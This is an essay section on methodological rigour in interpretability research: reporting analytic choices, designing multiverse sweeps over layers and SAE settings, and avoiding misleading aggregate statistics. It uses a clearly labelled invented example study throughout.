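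For each choice, readers need the value used, the alternatives tried, the data used to select that value, and the range of results. The table below gives these for an invented study of a 26-layer model, which claims that a probe can tell whether a sentence is about giving and that a single SAE latent at layer 14 detects such sentences with an AUROC of at least 0.85. The study uses 2,000 training, 500 validation and 500 test sentences, and every range comes from the test sentences.

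| Choice | Value used | Alternatives tried | Basis for the selection | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the probe | 14 | all 26 | validation sentences | 0.74–0.93; 0.91–0.93 from layer 10 to 20 |
| Pooling for the probe | mean | last token; maximum | validation sentences | 0.85–0.93 |
| SAE width | 65,536 | 16,384; 262,144 | fixed in advance, after an earlier paper | 0.86–0.91 |
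| SAE L0 | about 80 | about 40; about 160 | fixed in advance, after the same paper | 0.88–0.91 |
| Latent | best AUROC in each SAE | none | training sentences | unknown |
| Special tokens | left out | none | the SAE never saw them in training | unknown |
| Threshold for "detects" | 0.85 | 0.80; 0.90 | fixed in advance | 6 of 9 SAEs pass at 0.80 and 0.85, 2 of 9 at 0.90 |

The probe's score of 0.93 needs no correction for selection, because the test sentences were not used to choose layer 14. The entries marked "none" are also useful, because they show that the effect of those choices is unknown.

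A standard form would not capture every choice. Balaji and colleagues describe a study of data analyses by AI agents in which about a third of 1,120 recovered items fell outside a fixed list of analytic choices. One decision the list did not cover changed a conclusion. Researchers should compile the table by reading their own code, where they can see default settings and dropped tokens.

### A sweep in six steps

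1. Before looking at any results, write down the defensible options for each choice, with a source for each, such as a paper or software library that uses it. Mahale makes such citations part of the protocol for filing a circuit with a regulator.
2. Run the model once and store the activations of every layer. For 3,000 sentences of 25 tokens, a model with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per vector produces about 9 gigabytes at two bytes per number.
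3. Try every layer, pooling rule and threshold on the stored activations. None of this requires running the model again.
4. Use released dictionaries, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, to vary width and L0, and note any differences in their training data.
5. Cross the choices that might interact, which means running every combination of their options. Likely pairs are width and L0, layer and pooling, and ablation method and altered prompt.
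6. Report the range of results, the share of specifications that support the claim, and all failures, including crashes and specifications that gave no answer. Mahale also asks for the discard rate of each option, because an option that often fails has little weight in the final count.

If the full grid is too large, a researcher can run a sample of it, as Short et al. allow. A random 200 of 4,680 specifications would estimate the share that supports a claim to within about 7 percentage points. It could still miss rare exceptions. If 0.5 per cent of specifications contradict the claim, the sample has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them.

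### What one-at-a-time sweeps cost and miss

The design that uses the least compute starts from one specification and changes one choice at a time. For the made-up study with 26 layers, four pooling rules, three widths, five values of L0 and three thresholds, that means running 37 specifications instead of 4,680. The SAEs account for most of the compute. Suppose applying a released SAE to the stored activations takes one minute and training a new one takes six GPU-hours.

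| Design | SAEs | Specifications | Time with released SAEs | Time to train the SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice at a time | 32 | 37 | 32 minutes | 192 GPU-hours |
| Crossed, with five layers and three values of L0 | 45 | 540 | 45 minutes | 270 GPU-hours |
| Fully crossed | 390 | 4,680 | 6.5 hours | 2,340 GPU-hours |

The one-at-a-time design uses 26 of its 32 SAEs to cover every layer, although neighbouring layers usually give similar results. With 45 SAEs, 13 more than that design needs, a researcher can test every combination of choices at five well-spaced layers. A researcher who uses released SAEs can run even the full grid, which covers every layer, overnight.

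The extra SAEs are worth having because a one-at-a-time sweep never changes two settings together. These are the AUROCs of the best latent in the nine SAEs of the invented study:

| Width | L0 of 40 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 65,536 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 262,144 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

A one-at-a-time sweep from the middle cell covers the middle row and the middle column. All five of those SAEs pass the threshold of 0.85, but three of the four corners fail, so the sweep makes the claim look more robust than it is. With *k* choices of *m* options each, such a sweep covers 1 + *k*(*m* − 1) of the *m*^*k* combinations, which is 11 of 243 for five choices with three options each.

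In Mahale's circuits, ablation method alone explained 4 per cent of the variance in circuit size, while its interaction with the type of altered prompt explained 79 per cent. The same study shows why a sweep should track the claim itself rather than an intermediate quantity such as circuit size. The metric explained less than 1 per cent of that variance, yet fixing the metric reduced disagreement between the final statements more than fixing any other choice did.

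### Which claims need a sweep

One successful layer is enough to support the claim that some layer of this model carries information about giving, and poor scores at other layers do not count against it. The researcher can search all 26 layers in any way, then test the best one once on fresh sentences. If the probe classifies 90 of 100 new sentences correctly, half of them about giving, luck is not a plausible explanation. Nested cross-validation serves the same purpose when labelled sentences are scarce.

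The claim that "layer 14 is where the model represents giving" compares layer 14 with 25 other layers, so readers need the results for those layers and the uncertainty in the differences. They also need the results of an intervention, because the layer where a probe performs best is not necessarily the layer where the model uses the information.

A claim that no latent exists for a concept requires the widest search. If a researcher finds no latent for giving in one SAE, an SAE with a different width or L0 may still have one, as in the table above. A failed search supports at most a statement like "none of these nine SAEs has a latent that passes 0.85".

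To claim that dictionary A is better than dictionary B, researchers should try the same number of settings for each. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings for A and one for B, all the settings are equally good, and each score has an independent standard error of 0.01. The best score for A will be about 0.015 higher on average, from selection alone. Researchers should also use several training runs for both methods and make the final comparison on new data.

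The result of a sweep can also depend on the claim's level of description. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual latents changed between training runs while the subspaces they occupied stayed reproducible. They also cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model scale, although different components carried it out. A sweep could therefore undermine the claim that twelve particular heads perform a task without undermining the claim that the model performs it by copying. Hu and colleagues recommend testing a claim at adjacent levels, such as single units and whole populations, but do not ask for an exhaustive search.

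### Who decides what is defensible

The value of a sweep depends on which options it includes. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, classify decisions by what researchers know before they see the results. In a Type E decision, researchers have good reason to think the options are equivalent. In a Type N decision, they have good reason to think some options are better than others, and the worse ones do not belong in the sweep. In a Type U decision, they can't tell whether the options are equivalent, and Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend an openly exploratory sweep.

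Analytic options are not equivalent if one measures the concept less well, targets a different effect or gives a less precise estimate. One of Del Giudice and Gangestad's examples is a multiverse analysis of teenagers' well-being that included more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. About 80 per cent of the variance in scores on a full 25-item questionnaire is signal rather than noise, but they estimate only 14 per cent for a single item. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as 0.27 with the full questionnaire and 0.11 with one item, so the short versions pull the typical result towards zero.

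The random draw of prompts is usually a Type E decision. Whether to include special tokens when scoring an SAE that never trained on them is Type N, because including them makes the measurement worse. Zeroing an activation and swapping in another prompt's activation can target different effects, so they belong in separate sweeps. SAE width is often Type U, because differences between widths can reflect either the level of detail or errors such as absorption.

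Including unjustified options in a sweep can hide a real effect. If a study has five choices with two options each, and only one option in each pair is justified, Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that 1 in 32 specifications, or 3 per cent, is justified. With three options per choice, the figure is 0.4 per cent. If the effect is 0.20 in the one justified specification and zero in the other 31, the average effect is 0.006 and the median is zero.

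In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call these distinctions sensible in theory but doubt they will settle many disputes, because applying them depends on each researcher's knowledge of the subject and of statistics. They expect Type U decisions to be common and worry that researchers may judge options equivalent when the results suit them.

Orben and Przybylski concluded from a specification curve that the association between teenagers' well-being and digital technology use is small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their decisions, ran their own specification curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. The two sweeps did not settle the question, but both sides could identify the options they disagreed about.

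Some of the variation in a sweep may come from including analyses that answer different research questions. Rohrer and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Auspurg (2025) of a published set of multiverse analyses that had found large variability. Once Auspurg specified exactly what the models should estimate, many were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variability.

In *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis*, Riha, Siccha and colleagues (2024) argue that people can agree more easily on what makes a result good enough than on which choices are defensible. They start with many statistical models and remove those that predict poorly or whose computations remain unreliable after attempts to fix them. They also note that a researcher who refines a single model step by step may never find a model that contradicts the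 conclusion.

A circuit study could use the same approach and drop circuits that barely perform the task before counting how many support a claim. The researcher should set the filter in advance and report how many specifications it removed. The filter must also use a different measure from the reported result. Dropping every probe with an AUROC below 0.80 and then reporting that all the remaining probes score well would be circular. Even a reasonable filter can remove the right answer, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, where a filter based on reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary.

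### Shares and averages that mislead

The share of specifications that support a claim depends on how densely the researcher sampled each choice, so 80 per cent support does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the claim is true. Suppose a claim holds at an L0 of 80 or more and fails at 20. A researcher who tests 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 will report 80 per cent support, and one who tests only 20 and 80 will report 50 per cent. Rohrer and colleagues call the mistake of reading the share as a probability the "illusion of probability", a term they take from Hall and colleagues (2022).

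The alternative is to treat every result that appears in any justified specification as possible, however rare it is. Rohrer and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually unattractive, partly because journals reward confirmation. It also gives too much influence to a single badly chosen option. A practical compromise is to report the share of specifications that support the claim separately for each option. In the invented study, the claim about the latent holds in all three SAEs with 65,536 latents, two of three with 16,384 and one of three with 262,144. This breakdown is more informative than the total of six out of nine.

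Averaging over all specifications can even reverse the direction of a difference. Mahale found that two specifications led to different statements 73 per cent of the time, while their circuits differed in getting a prompt right 40 per cent of the time. This suggests that the statements exaggerate the differences between circuits. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the gap was below the study's 10-point criterion at six of ten sizes. At five of the ten sizes, the circuits' answers differed more often than the statements did.

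The pooled figure went wrong because the specifications selected circuits of very different sizes. Mahale considers this a general risk in multiverse analyses and so reports each pooled figure next to the figures for fixed sizes. The same precaution makes sense for SAE studies that compare lists of latents, because a wider dictionary or a looser threshold usually gives a longer list.

### Sweeps that hunt for a result

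A researcher who sweeps 4,680 specifications could also pick the best result and report it as the main analysis. Rohrer and colleagues point out that researchers may leave out an entire multiverse analysis if it does not support their conclusion, as they can with any robustness check.

The main safeguard is to choose the analytic options before seeing their results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses AI agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers. The agents that rebuild and review the data may not estimate the effect of interest. Another agent sets the grid of specifications and the statistical tests before any agent runs an alternative analysis, and no agent may read published critiques of the paper being reanalysed.

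Along with the time-stamped analysis plan, Mahale drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that neither result could be presented as a surprise. Mahale also logged every deviation from the plan, with its date and whether Mahale had already seen the result it affected. Balaji and colleagues built a tool that shows reviewers where analyses diverge but not how each option would change the outcome, so that they focus on whether the options make sense.

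These safeguards are weaker in interpretability studies than in studies that have yet to collect their data, because anyone can download GPT-2 small and run a private sweep before registering a plan. A time stamp cannot rule this out. Results from the same grid on a model or task new to the researcher would be better evidence.

### Published recommendations and the case for free exploration

Méloux and colleagues make the most specific recommendations for circuits. They ask researchers to repeat the search on at least 100 resampled datasets, as they did, and to report the average Jaccard similarity between the circuits and the variation in the circuits' error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average similarity is above 0.8. Two circuits of 18 connections each reach 0.8 if they share 16. Méloux and colleagues' own circuits averaged 0.56. When the average is too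 low, they ask researchers to add a caveat rather than withhold the result. They also want researchers to vary the strength of the intervention and to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

The 0.8 minimum applies only to changes in the sample of inputs. A circuit could easily meet it and still change completely under another metric, and in Mahale's study the sample of prompts mattered least of the choices. The measure also treats all connections alike, so disagreement about minor connections can hide the stability of the main ones, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the 0.8 figure as a starting point for discussion, and the measure works better as one number to report than as a pass mark.

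In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for guidelines that the research community would write and keep revising on a shared platform. Their motivating example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because the methods differed.

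Lan and colleagues give examples of what a standard might contain, though they do not offer a finished one. Researchers would report the type of intervention, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format so that an auditor could recompute the results. For activation patching, the auditor would also repeat the analysis with other metrics, altered prompts, and different random seeds and prompt sets.

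They illustrate this with an invented audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The original study scores components by how much they raise the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have a negligible or negative effect, and the auditors reject the study's central claim. The auditors assume logit difference is the right metric, which makes this a Type N decision. If both metrics were defensible, they should have reported that the conclusion depends on the metric.

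There is a good case for leaving exploratory work free of such demands. Lan and colleagues say that a new field benefits from starting out free-form, and that innovative exploration should be the norm while good practice remains unclear. They also respond to the objections that standards would stifle creativity, that the field is too young for them, and that its methods change too fast. They argue that guidelines should set only minimal requirements, remain open to revision, and not be trusted until people have tested them in practice. They add that general methods such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, and that a larger and more varied field would be harder to organise later.

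These replies answer the worry about creativity better than the worry about timing. Activation patching may last, but opinions about its best settings and about tests can change. A guideline written a year or two ago might well have required the two SAEBench ablation tests that Chanin now advises against, giving researchers a reason to prefer worse dictionaries. This is an argument for requiring disclosure before requiring any particular setting or test, because a record of what someone did stays useful when opinions change.

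A full sweep would also be a poor use of time at the start of a project. Someone browsing latents for ideas makes dozens of small choices in an afternoon, and most of the ideas lead nowhere. Hu and colleagues likewise say that a single study need address only some of their principles, which they do not intend as a static checklist. Researchers can still disclose their choices in exploratory work, because a sentence such as "we chose layer 14 after looking at a plot of all 26" takes a few seconds to write. The sweep can wait until someone wants to claim that layer 14 is special, or to rely on that claim in an audit.
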